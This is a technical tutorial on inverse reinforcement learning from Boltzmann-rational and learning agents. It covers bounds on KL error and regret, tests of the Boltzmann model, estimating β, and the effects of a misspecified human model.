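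Jacq and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the best possible score was 5.68. The learner's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 in one update, and an agent trained on the reward recovered from that update scored 5.68. When the observer had 1,000 sampled choices per update instead of exact policies, and assumed a β less than half the true one, its agent still outscored a learner that used the assumed algorithm, 4.68 to 4.18. When the learner used Q-learning, a different algorithm, the observer's agent scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99.

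Many learners instead adjust policy parameters in small steps along the gradient of expected reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each step is linear in the weights, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) recovers the weights by least squares. In the paper's grid world, this method worked for four learning algorithms, including Q-learning, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on a policy-gradient learner. The estimated gradients are noisy, and in the error bound part of this noise doesn't average out over more learning steps, so the observer needs more data from each policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) extends the approach to rewards represented by a neural network.

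A learner can also reveal preferences that a fixed Boltzmann agent cannot. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If there is so much noise that each button gives each fruit half the time, an agent who knows this presses both equally often, regardless of which fruit it prefers. A learner who doesn't know this and gets an apple from the first button is more likely to press it again if they like apples.

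They also built an environment with four candidate rewards that lead to the same fixed Boltzmann policy. The observer could not tell the rewards apart by watching a fixed agent, but could identify the true one by watching a learner with β = 5. The learner's value estimates all started at zero, so shaping that raised every action value in a state made the first action she tried look better than the untried ones, and she repeated it more often. To identify the reward this way, the observer must know her initial estimates and learning rule.

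### Mistaking a learner for a noisy expert

In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, Giles and Chan had an observer treat a learner as a fixed Boltzmann agent. After 181 trajectories, the observer's average probability for the true reward was barely above the 4 percent it started with. The early trajectories did the most harm, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. The observer still did well in most cases when it assumed that the agent was learning but used the wrong parameters for the learning rule.

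The mistake can perpetuate itself when the observer also acts. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors pair a learner with an assistant that intercepts her requests and serves whatever she has asked for most often. Suppose she knows how good tea is, tries coffee once and gets a bad cup. She goes back to asking for tea, the assistant keeps serving it, and neither finds out that coffee is usually better. Serving the most requested drink would be a sound policy if her requests were noisy reports of settled tastes. A better assistant would first serve coffee a few more times so she could form an accurate opinion.

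### Paying the learner to reveal her preferences

An observer who can change the rewards may not need to know the learning rule. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a principal add payments to a no-regret learner's own rewards. If the principal raises the payment for juice until the tea drinker switches, the switch may come long after the payment has become large enough, because a no-regret learner responds to her whole history.

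Zhang and colleagues instead set up a game in which the principal chooses payments to minimise the learner's total reward and the learner tries to maximise it. If the payments must add up to 1.5 and her rewards are 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for juice, the principal does best by paying 0 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 1 for juice. Every drink is then worth 1 to her, and any other division would make some drink worth more than 1. When both sides use no-regret algorithms, the principal's average payments approach this division, so they can be used to estimate the gaps between her rewards. Learning the gaps to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², times a polynomial in the number of actions. The procedure works even for the tea drinker, because she would have regret if she ignored a large enough payment for juice.

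## Step six: bound the KL and best-response error for a learning agent

For an observer of a Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound only on the sup-norm error. In May 2026 they conjectured that some method of estimating rewards also keeps the cumulative KL error low:

- Conjecture 1, for the stateless setting: at most of order β√(|A|T).
- Conjecture 2, for the sequential setting: at most of order β√T times a polynomial in |S| and |A|.

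As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of either.

Neither statement includes the learning bound f, although an observer can hardly learn the woman's tastes faster than she does. Whether Conjecture 1 is true depends on f. It holds if f(n) is of order √n and fails if f(n) = n^α with α above 3/4. For α between 1/2 and 3/4, it holds for each fixed β, but no single constant works for every β. These conclusions rest on the derivations below, which combine published work but have not themselves been published.

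### Betting on the learner's next choice

Let a_1, …, a_n be the woman's first n orders and p_n their observed frequencies, which serve as the estimated policy. Let π_i be her own policy in round i, and e_i the largest error in her reward estimate that round. The learning bound requires that e_1 + … + e_n ≤ f(n) after every round n.

The log-likelihood identity from step three gives

n KL(p_n ‖ p*) = Σ_i log( 1/p*(a_i) ) − n H(p_n)

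To bound the entropy term, use Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to every count, to forecast each order from the earlier ones. Let L be the product of its probabilities for the orders that actually occurred. For tea, tea, coffee, L = 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/30. In general, 1/L is the number of records with the same counts (here 3) times the number of possible sets of counts (here 10). All records with the same counts have probability exp(−nH(p_n)) under p_n, so there are at most exp(nH(p_n)) of them. The number of possible sets of counts is the binomial coefficient C(n + |A| − 1, |A| − 1), which is at most (n + 1)^(|A| − 1). Hence

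n H(p_n) ≥ log(1/L) − (|A| − 1) log(n + 1)

*Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026) uses the same binomial coefficient to bound what a forecaster loses by not knowing the best fixed distribution in advance.

Now imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on every order, at odds that are fair under the woman's current policy. A stake on action a pays 1/π_i(a) times its size if she chooses a. The gambler divides all their money among the actions in the proportions that Laplace's rule gives. After n orders they have

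M_n = L / ( π_1(a_1) × … × π_n(a_n) )

Because the odds are fair, the gambler's expected money after the next order equals their current money, whatever has happened so far. M_n is therefore a nonnegative martingale with mean 1. The probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, a result that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's 1939 work on betting strategies. So with probability at least 1 − δ, log M_n stays below log(1/δ) in every round.

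It remains to compare the woman's policy with p*. An error of e_i in her rewards changes βR(a) by at most βe_i and the logarithm of the normalising sum by at most βe_i. The log-probability of any action therefore changes by at most 2βe_i, as *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) also shows. Putting everything together, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every n,

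n KL(p_n ‖ p*) ≤ 2βf(n) + (|A| − 1) log(n + 1) + log(1/δ)

If the woman already knows her tastes, f is zero, and the result is essentially a bound that *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) proves for independent draws from a fixed distribution. Learning adds only the term 2βf(n) to that bound.

The argument requires only that the woman chooses her policy before each order and that her estimates satisfy the learning bound. It doesn't use the rewards she receives, so it also covers random rewards, a case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues left open.

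### Adding up the rounds

With f(n) = √n, dividing by n and summing over the rounds after the first gives

cumulative KL error ≤ 4β√T + (1 + log T) × ( (|A| − 1) log T + log(1/δ) )

For a fixed β and a fixed number of actions, this is of order √T.

When there are many actions and few rounds, the logarithmic terms can exceed β√(|A|T), but a small change to the method fixes this. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is at least 1. The observer treats all actions as equally good for the first |A| rounds, which adds at most β per round to the sum, and then switches to the observed frequencies. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* bounds the logarithm of the binomial coefficient by (|A| − 1) log(e(1 + n/(|A| − 1))). With this bound, the counting terms add up to at most 4√(|A|T). The whole sum is then of order β√(|A|T) for any fixed δ, as Conjecture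 1 requires.

To keep the estimated rewards finite when the woman hasn't yet tried some action, the observer can mix a 1/t share of the uniform policy into the estimate in round t. Because KL divergence is convex in its first argument, this adds at most KL(uniform ‖ p*)/t to the error in that round. In the drinks example, the added error totals about 3 over 10,000 mornings.

### A learner who is too slow

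Suppose two actions have true rewards ε and −ε, or the other way round, with ε = T^(α−1). In both cases the learner believes that each action is worth 0, and she keeps this belief for T rounds. After n ≤ T rounds her errors total nT^(α−1), which is at most n^α, so she satisfies the learning bound.

She chooses uniformly in both cases, so her choices cannot tell the observer which rewards are true. If p₁ and p₂ are the two Boltzmann policies, the inequality used for the tea drinker in step five gives, for any estimated policy p,

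KL(p ‖ p₁) + KL(p ‖ p₂) ≥ 2 log cosh(βε)

Under one of the two rewards, the cumulative KL error is therefore at least

T log cosh( βT^(α−1) ) ≈ ½ β² T^(2α−1)

When α is above 3/4, the exponent is above 1/2, and Conjecture 1 fails for every β above zero. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the observer's error is at least 31,000 after a million rounds, while β√(|A|T) is 1,400. After 100 million rounds, the error is at least 1.25 million, while β√(|A|T) is 14,000.

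This learner receives ε or −ε every round and ignores it. The definition of a Boltzmann learner allows this, since it limits only the size of her errors. A learner who remembered fixed rewards would know them all after trying every action, and f would stop growing. If the rewards are random and she averages what she receives, her error after n rounds is usually about 1/√n, and f(n) is of order √n. Conjecture 1 therefore holds for at least one natural kind of learner.

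The learning bound must also hold at every round, as the proof of the sup-norm bound requires. If it held only at round T, a learner choosing between rewards of ½ and −½ could treat them as equal for 2T^α rounds and estimate them correctly afterwards. The observer's cumulative error would then be at least 2T^α log cosh(β/2), which grows faster than √T when α > 1/2.

### Learning bounds between √n and n^(3/4)

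For α between 1/2 and 3/4 and fixed β, the correct rate is the one the midpoint example forces, about β²T^(2α−1), which is less than √T. The betting argument gives a larger total of order βT^α, which exceeds √T.

The proof starts from the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) used in step three, which *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) also derives. χ² is the sum of (p_n(a) − p*(a))²/p*(a) over the actions. As in step five, the difference p_n − p* consists of sampling noise and the effect of the learner's mistakes. K denotes the sum of 1/p*(a) over all actions.

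By the bound in step five, the learner's mistakes change each average probability by at most βf(n)/(2n). Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant ½ behind this bound cannot be lowered. The mistakes therefore contribute at most

W_n = β²K f(n)² / (4n²)

to χ². For the noise, the count of action a in round i has variance π_i(a)(1 − π_i(a)), which exceeds p*(a)(1 − p*(a)) by at most βe_i/2. Deviations in different rounds are uncorrelated, so the noise contributes, in expectation, at most

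V_n = (|A| − 1)/n + βK f(n)/(2n²)

By the triangle inequality for root-mean-square errors,

expected KL error after n rounds ≤ log( 1 + (√V_n + √W_n)² )

The learner's mistakes now contribute an amount proportional to the square of f(n)/n. If f(n) = n^α with α above 1/2, the sum over T rounds is of order T^(2α−1), the same power of T as in the midpoint example. This is at most order √T when α is no more than 3/4. If f(n) = √n, the sum grows as log T, so for fixed β the √T from the betting argument is far too pessimistic in the long run.

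The drawback is that K can grow exponentially with β. Some dependence on β beyond the conjectured factor is unavoidable. In the midpoint example with β = T^(1−α), the observer loses at least log cosh(1) ≈ 0.43 per round, or 0.43T in total. The bound in Conjecture 1 is only of order T^(3/2 − α), which grows more slowly than T for every α above 1/2. So √n is the fastest-growing power of n for which the conjecture can hold with one constant for all β.

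The exponential factor does affect the counting estimator's actual error. Suppose that in about n^α of the first n rounds the learner mistakes the worst action for the best and takes it, and that it is right in the other rounds. The worst action then has a frequency of about n^(α−1), while its true probability is roughly exp(−β). As long as n^(1−α) is much smaller than exp(β), the KL error is of order βn^(α−1), as in the betting bound. With α = 0.6 and β = 10, the faster rate applies only after tens of billions of rounds.

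A better estimator might avoid the exponential factor. If the observer could see the learner's estimates, any two rewards compatible with the first n estimates would differ by at most 2f(n)/n. Choosing any compatible reward would then give a KL error of at most 2β²f(n)²/n². Whether an observer who sees only choices can do as well remains open.

### When β is small

The bound β√(|A|T) goes to zero as β does, but the sampling noise in the counts doesn't. With three actions, β = 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.17, while the expected cumulative KL error from counting is about 10. The agent chooses almost uniformly, and the observer mistakes chance differences in the counts for differences in reward.

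The remedy is to treat all actions as equal for longer. Suppose that β is at most 1 and that both the true rewards and the learner's estimates lie between 0 and 1. By the conversion in step two, equal estimates have a KL error of at most β²/8 per round. If the observer keeps them for |A|/β² rounds before switching to counting, the total KL error over those rounds is at most |A|/8.

With such a small β, the learner's probabilities are always within a factor of exp(2βe_i) of the true ones. Using this factor in place of K, we can show that the noise contributes at most 7.4|A|/n to the expected χ², and the learner's mistakes at most 41β²f(n)²/n². If f(n) is at most n^(3/4), these terms add up to order β√(|A|T) over the remaining rounds, so Conjecture 1 holds in expectation for small β. In the example with β = 0.001, the switch would come after three million rounds, and the error over the first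 10,000 rounds is at most 0.00125.

### The sequential setting

When actions affect later states, the observer can run the same argument separately in each state, with action values in place of rewards. The gambler for state s bets only when the learner is there. After N(s) visits, with probability at least 1 − δ in all states at once, the KL error in state s is at most

( 2βf(N(s)) + (|A| − 1) log(N(s) + 1) + log(|S|/δ) ) / N(s)

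Suppose that f(N) = √N and apply the visit weights √(N(s)/(t − 1)) that Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest. The leading term for each state in round t becomes 2β/√(t − 1), however many times the learner has visited it. The other terms shrink at least as fast, because log(N + 1)/√N never exceeds 0.81. Summing over states and rounds gives

weighted cumulative KL error ≤ |S|√T × ( 4β + 1.7(|A| − 1) + 2 log(|S|/δ) )

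When β is at least 1 and δ is fixed, this has the form in Conjecture 2. For smaller β, the observer can again start with equal values in each state, which gives the conjectured form up to a logarithmic factor if the action values and the learner's estimates of them lie between 0 and 1. Conjecture 2 also fails for α above 3/4, because a problem with one state is a special case.

We can avoid the factor |S| in the leading term by weighting each state by its share of visits. If we multiply the gamblers' winnings together, the product is still a martingale, and it bounds the sum of N(s) × KL error over all states. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses such a product to estimate transition probabilities for every state and action, and *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) adapts it to test hypotheses about Markov chains. Since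 the sum of √N(s) over states is at most √(|S|(t − 1)), the leading term becomes 4β√(|S|T).

### Best-response regret

A cumulative KL error of order √T guarantees only regret of order T^(3/4) when the gaps between rewards can be arbitrarily small (step two). The sup-norm bound from step five gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but multiplied by 1/κ, which can be exponential in β.

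A more direct argument gives the better rate without the exponential factor. By the lemmas behind the sup-norm bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every observed frequency is within

η_n = √( 2 log(2|A|T/δ) / n ) + βf(n)/(2n)

of the true probability, in every round. Suppose the most frequent action is b, with regret r. Since b appears at least as often as the best action a*, its true probability is at most 2η_n lower. We also know that p*(b) = p*(a*) exp(−βr) and that p*(a*) is at least 1/|A|, so

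1 − exp(−βr) ≤ 2|A| η_n

If no two rewards differ by more than B, it follows that r ≤ 2|A|(B + 1/β) η_n. With f(n) = √n, the sum over T rounds after the first is

cumulative best-response regret ≤ 2|A| (B + 1/β) × ( 2√( 2T log(2|A|T/δ) ) + β√T )

This is of order √T up to a logarithm, and for large β it grows only linearly with β. The final step, which shows that close probabilities imply small regret, comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof that bounds regret by KL error. Applying this step directly to the frequencies avoids the square root that Pinsker's inequality would introduce.

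No method can improve on √T regret in the midpoint example with α = 1/2. Whichever action the observer ranks first is worse by 2/√T under one of the two rewards, so the regret is at least √T under one of them. For other values of α, the same argument gives a lower bound of T^α.

In the sequential setting, no comparable bound is possible under the paper's definition of regret. The two-door example from step five applies even if the learner knows all the action values from the start, because a low KL error in the states she visits cannot make up for the loss from a wrong first guess. The argument from the stateless setting still bounds the regret of each choice in those states when regret is measured by action values.

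### The drinks example in numbers

Let the rewards for tea, coffee and juice be 1, 0.5 and 0, with β = 2, f(n) = √n and δ = 0.05. The table compares bounds on the cumulative errors. Serving juice every time gives the largest possible regret, 1 per morning. The sup-norm row uses the largest possible κ, 0.09.

| Bound | 10,000 mornings | 100 million mornings |
|---|---|---|
| KL error if the observer always calls the drinks equal | 3,090 | 30.9 million |
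| KL error, betting argument | 910 | 80,000 |
| Expected KL error, χ² argument | 220 | 500 |
| Regret, from the sup-norm bound | 10,000 | 3.4 million |
| Regret, from the betting bound on KL error | 10,000 | 9.8 million |
| Regret, directly from the frequencies | 6,800 | 1.1 million |
| Regret, directly from the frequencies and the true gaps | 690 | 1,060 |

For comparison, β√(|A|T) is 346 after 10,000 mornings, although Conjecture 1 doesn't specify the constant in front of it. Allowing for the woman's own learning adds 794 of the 910 in the betting bound, and the logarithmic penalty for using counts adds most of the rest.

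Over 10,000 mornings, neither the sup-norm bound nor the conversion from KL error usefully limits regret, since neither rules out serving juice every day. The direct bound is only a little better, because it must also hold when drinks are almost equally good. Here the gaps are large. Tea's true probability exceeds juice's by 0.58 and coffee's by 0.42. With probability at least 95 percent, the observer stops ranking juice first after about 480 mornings and coffee first after about 900. Even if every earlier recommendation were as bad as the bound permits, the total loss would be 690.

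## Step seven: test the Boltzmann assumption and the value of β

The methods so far assume that the agent follows a Boltzmann policy, and most also assume that the observer knows β. A good fit in one environment is no evidence that the agent follows a Boltzmann policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is the softmax of some action values, and that any action values correspond to some reward. Step one showed the same for soft-optimal agents. The model would perfectly fit someone who chose drinks by rolling a die or someone who usually ordered the drink they liked least, but the observer would infer the wrong tastes.

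### Tests that the model can fail

The model becomes testable when choices in one situation have to predict choices in another. The simplest test changes the menu. Under the Boltzmann policy, removing juice leaves the log-odds of tea against coffee unchanged, and in the original tally of 67 teas and 24 coffees they were 1.03. Suppose the café then runs out of juice for a hundred mornings, and she orders tea 62 times and coffee 38 times. The log-odds fall to 0.49. The standard error of the difference is

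√(1/67 + 1/24 + 1/62 + 1/38) = 0.31

so the drop of 0.54 is 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. With five times as many mornings and the same proportions, it would be 3.8 standard errors, and the observer should reject the model.

If pairwise choices are Boltzmann-rational, the log-odds around any three options sum to zero, because each is β times a reward gap and the three gaps cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. The log-odds sum to 3 log 2 = 2.08, so no reward fits. Choices can fail this test even when the majorities form no cycle. In step three's example, tea narrowly beats both other drinks, but coffee easily beats juice. The log-odds of tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea are 0.41, 1.99 and −0.41,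 which sum to 1.99. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of that sum is only 0.42.

Dong and colleagues consider judgments pooled from many people, which can fail the test even when every individual fits the model. Suppose three people all have β = 1 and give their first, second and third choices rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each person passes the test, but on average they choose A over B, B over C and C over A 52.7 percent of the time each, and the log-odds sum to 0.33. Testing the model of individual choice therefore requires enough data to test each person separately.

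In sequential problems, one reward should explain the agent's behaviour in several environments. Step one gave |S| × |A| equations that two policies must satisfy. If the two environments identify the reward up to a constant, doing so uses 2|S| − 1 of the equations and leaves |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 as checks. For the two-state agent, which has two actions, that is one check. The agent stayed with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Suppose that after someone blocks the way out of A, it stays in A with probability 0.17. Under the model, it must then stay in B with probability 0.27. If it still stays in B with probability 0.5, no reward fits both environments. The observer can run this check without knowing β, provided β is the same in both environments, because β only multiplies the equations by a common factor.

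A second environment can also show which kind of Boltzmann agent the observer is watching. In the two-door example, the soft-optimal visitor takes the right door 71 percent of the time. If one of the three options behind that door is removed, the rate falls to 62 percent. For an agent that applies softmax to ordinary action values and also starts at 71 percent, the rate would stay the same, because the best option behind the door would be as good as before.

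An observer with only one menu can compare estimates from the first and second halves of the record. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the agent's tastes may have changed or it may still be learning. The observer can also check the order of the choices. If the woman's 24 coffees in a hundred mornings fell in random order, the chance that no two were on consecutive days would be about one in 1,500. So if no two were, she is probably avoiding the drink she had the day before, and the observer should include the previous day's drink in the state.

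A failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The woman might choose more carefully from a short menu, which would change β but not her tastes. The observer can check for this if the two menus share at least three options, because a change in β alone multiplies every log-odds by the same factor.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose commuters drive half the time and take a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of car against red bus stay at one, and the blue bus is as likely as the red one, so each option is chosen a third of the time. But people who don't care about colour would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960, using the example of two recordings of the same symphony.

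An observer who fits the model before and after the change gets two different values for the red bus relative to the car:

before: (1/β) log( ½ / ½ ) = 0

after: (1/β) log( ¼ / ½ ) = −(log 2)/β

With β = 1, adding a second identical bus lowers the inferred reward of the first by log 2 ≈ 0.69, although nothing about the first bus has changed. With k identical buses, the drop would be (log k)/β. The inferred reward therefore depends on how finely the menu divides the options.

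In random utility terms, the Boltzmann formula fails here because it requires an independent shock to each option's utility, which gives the buses two chances to beat the car. But a commuter who feels like taking the bus this morning feels that way about both buses, so the two shocks are correlated.

Economists often handle this with a nested logit model, which puts similar options in a group and gives the group a value of

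(λ/β) log Σ_a exp( βR(a)/λ )

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the shocks within the group are more alike. If the car and both buses have equal rewards, the buses' combined share is 2^λ/(1 + 2^λ). This is two thirds at λ = 1, the ordinary Boltzmann model, and approaches one half as λ goes to zero. The three-option menu alone can't separate a low λ from a low reward for buses, so the observer needs data from another menu to estimate λ.

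The same issue arises in sequential decisions. A soft-optimal agent assigns a higher value to a state with duplicate actions, so an observer who models a driver this way has to decide whether two lanes of the same road are one action or two.

### What an unknown β leaves undetermined

Even when the model is right, one policy reveals only the product β × R, as the drinks tally showed for one-step choices. The same holds for a soft-optimal agent, because multiplying the soft Bellman equation by β shows that βQ_soft solves the same equation with reward βR and rationality parameter 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game.

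If the true parameter is β and the observer assumes β̂, the normalised reward estimate converges to (β/β̂)R* as data grows. This limit identifies the best action and ranks all policies correctly, so best-response regret is zero. EPIC and STARC distances are also zero because they ignore scale. The KL error is zero too if the observer computes the estimated policy with the same β̂. But the sup-norm error is |β/β̂ − 1| times the largest absolute value of the normalised reward. For drinks worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and a true β of 2, an observer who assumes β = 1 estimates the gaps between rewards at twice their true size, and the sup-norm error is 0.5 even with unlimited data.

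Without the scale of the reward, an observer can tell that serving coffee instead of tea would be a mistake, but not how much reward would be lost. Forecasts for a new environment still work if β stays the same there, because they require only βR. Adding up two people's rewards does require the scale, because a customer who orders almost nothing but tea may love tea or may just choose carefully.

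### Ways to fix the scale

A known reward gap is enough to determine β. Suppose the café takes one euro off the price of juice, and the odds of choosing juice over tea triple. If the discount adds one euro's worth of reward to juice and changes nothing else, β is log 3 ≈ 1.1 per euro, and the observer can express every reward gap in euros.

Another way to estimate β is to give people a task whose reward the observer already knows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) calls this calibration and fits β by maximum likelihood. For one-step choices, this means choosing the β at which the model's expected reward equals the average reward the person earned. For example, if someone can earn 2, 1 or 0 points per choice and averages 1.58, the fitted β is about 1. Random choice would average 1 point, and perfect choice would average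 2. In simulations, the average error in the fitted β was between 0.05 and 0.06, depending on the type of feedback. The method assumes that people adopt the assigned reward and are as careful on the real task as in calibration.

Games provide less help with the scale than one might expect. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, infer payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, where each player follows a Boltzmann policy given the other's mix of actions. Their method requires a known β, which Virk and colleagues set out to estimate along with the payoffs. Payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with weights w. Taking ratios of action probabilities, as in the one-player case, gives linear equations

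Xw = y/β

where y contains the log-ratios and X depends on the features and on how often the players take each action. If X has full column rank and play isn't uniform, the equations determine βw, and hence the direction of w but not its length. Virk and colleagues assume that the length is known, and this assumption fixes the scale. If they assume twice the true length, the estimated β is half the true one, but the direction is unaffected.

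The test of the estimator used random games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observed plays. The true β was 0.5 and the true weight vector had length 1.

| Method | β | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.12 |
| Liao and colleagues, correct β | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Liao and colleagues, β too high | 1 | 0.50 |
| Liao and colleagues, β too low | 0.25 | 1.04 |

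The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weights have length 1, so doubling the assumed β halves the estimated weights and gives an error of 0.5, while halving it doubles them and gives an error of 1. The joint estimator probably does slightly better than the method with the correct β because it also uses the true length of the weights.

A game can, however, reveal one player's β relative to the other's. Virk and colleagues assume that both players have the same β. If the two β values differ, the players' equations still share the weights w, and enough independent equations determine the ratio of the β values.

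### Fitting β to people with systematic biases

People also make errors that no β describes, and Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β still helps when they do. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured cells, where the reward depended on colour. The observer fitted β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. They measured regret on a scale where the best possible policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

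A myopic person used too low a discount factor, an optimistic one overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and an extremal one gave too much weight to the most intense moments. Fitting β instead of assuming β = 1 reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias but not under optimism. For myopia and extremal bias combined, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two are not clearly different.

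The fitted β for a myopic person was about the same whatever the reward, so calibration carried over to the new task. For an optimistic person, β varied more, and at the strongest settings no candidate reward came close to fitting the behaviour. When the myopic discount factor was 0.1, the model fitted well and β was stable, but almost all the candidate rewards fitted equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was right.

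β matters in these experiments because every candidate reward is a vector of length one. An observer who assumes too high a β can't compensate by shrinking the reward, and has to explain mistakes by changing which colours the person prefers. Suppose the woman orders coffee once when tea is better by 1. Under her true reward, this choice has a probability of at most exp(−β̂), which is about one in 22,000 if the observer assumes β̂ = 10. A single mistake can then almost rule out the truth. Assuming too low a β mostly makes the observer less certain, and in the simulations it hardly raised regret, although it did increase the squared error in the reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

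The choice of β also affects whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations are more informative when people choose carefully, but comparing two trajectories is more informative when they choose noisily, because a demonstration can go wrong in many uninformative ways. In a study where seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations. It helped even more when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered them almost perfectly.

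### Lowering β for suspect judgments

A single fitted β treats all of a person's choices as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The comparison then gets

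β = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−k(θ − D)) )

where validation data set the threshold θ and the steepness k. The more suspect the choice, the closer β is to zero.

Suppose that for one pair of answers, n₁ labels favour the correct answer and have β₁, while n₂ labels favour the biased answer and have β₂. The log-likelihood is concave in the reward gap, and its slope at a gap of zero is ½(n₁β₁ − n₂β₂), so the fitted reward favours the correct answer exactly when n₁β₁ > n₂β₂. If three quarters of the labels are biased, the correct labels need more than three times the β of the biased ones. If all labels share one β, it cancels from the inequality, and the fitted reward favours whichever answer has more labels.

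Horter and colleagues trained on questions designed to elicit about 30 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer at chosen rates. They used the learned reward to fine-tune a language model, and measured how often it then gave the correct answer:

| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 throughout | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
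| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.4 percent. With three biased labels for every correct one, other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1, as the inequality predicts.

The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. The score rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline for 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was less than 55 percent accurate. The questions had correct answers and the labels were simulated, so the experiment shows that a competent judge can outweigh bad labels. It doesn't test whether the method recovers what real annotators value when there is no correct answer.

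### Which modelling errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse what an observer with unlimited data would learn about the reward function if it assumed a wrong model of the agent's behaviour. The table lists the modelling errors that are harmless under two standards.

| Model the observer assumes | The learned reward has the right optimal policies | The learned reward ranks all policies correctly |
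|---|---|---|
| Softmax over ordinary action values | if every action has positive probability and the optimal ones are the most likely | if only β is wrong |
| Soft-optimal policy | no simple condition | if only β is wrong |
| Perfect optimality | no error is harmless | no error is harmless |

The exponential form therefore isn't needed to find the best policy in the observed environment, as long as the agent never chooses a worse action more often than the best one. A soft-optimal agent can violate this condition, for example when it prefers the door with more options behind it. A wrong β is also tolerable only if β is the same in every state, though it may depend on the reward function.

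The table assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in either, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of about half the maximum for some true reward.

For example, suppose the two-state agent's true discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51 and infers the reward log π, under which staying in A is best. But the agent's true reward might be the member of the set from step one with c(A) = −600 and c(B) = 0, which produces the same behaviour at γ = 0.5. Under that reward, leaving A is better by about 10 for a planner with γ = 0.51.

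This example needs rewards in the hundreds, while the agent behaves as if the difference between its actions were about 1. Because c is the agent's soft value function, an error of Δγ in the discount factor distorts the inferred reward by at most |Δγ| times the range of c. If soft values differ by at most 10 between states, an error of 0.01 changes the reward by no more than 0.1 per step. But when γ is 0.99, values can range over about a hundred times the range of the rewards, so the same error in γ can distort the inferred reward by as much as that range. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. For far-sighted agents, the restriction would have to limit the range of values as well as the rewards.

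They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This can happen when the agent is almost indifferent, because a slight preference and its opposite then produce nearly the same behaviour. A reversed ranking is the largest possible error under a STARC distance, although the loss in true reward may be tiny.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too have a negative result. With continuous actions, for any dataset, there is a true policy extremely close to the assumed one for which maximum likelihood gives a very wrong reward. The construction changes the policy only at the exact actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action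 is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. Better models of people then guarantee a smaller bound on the error. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including some with human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

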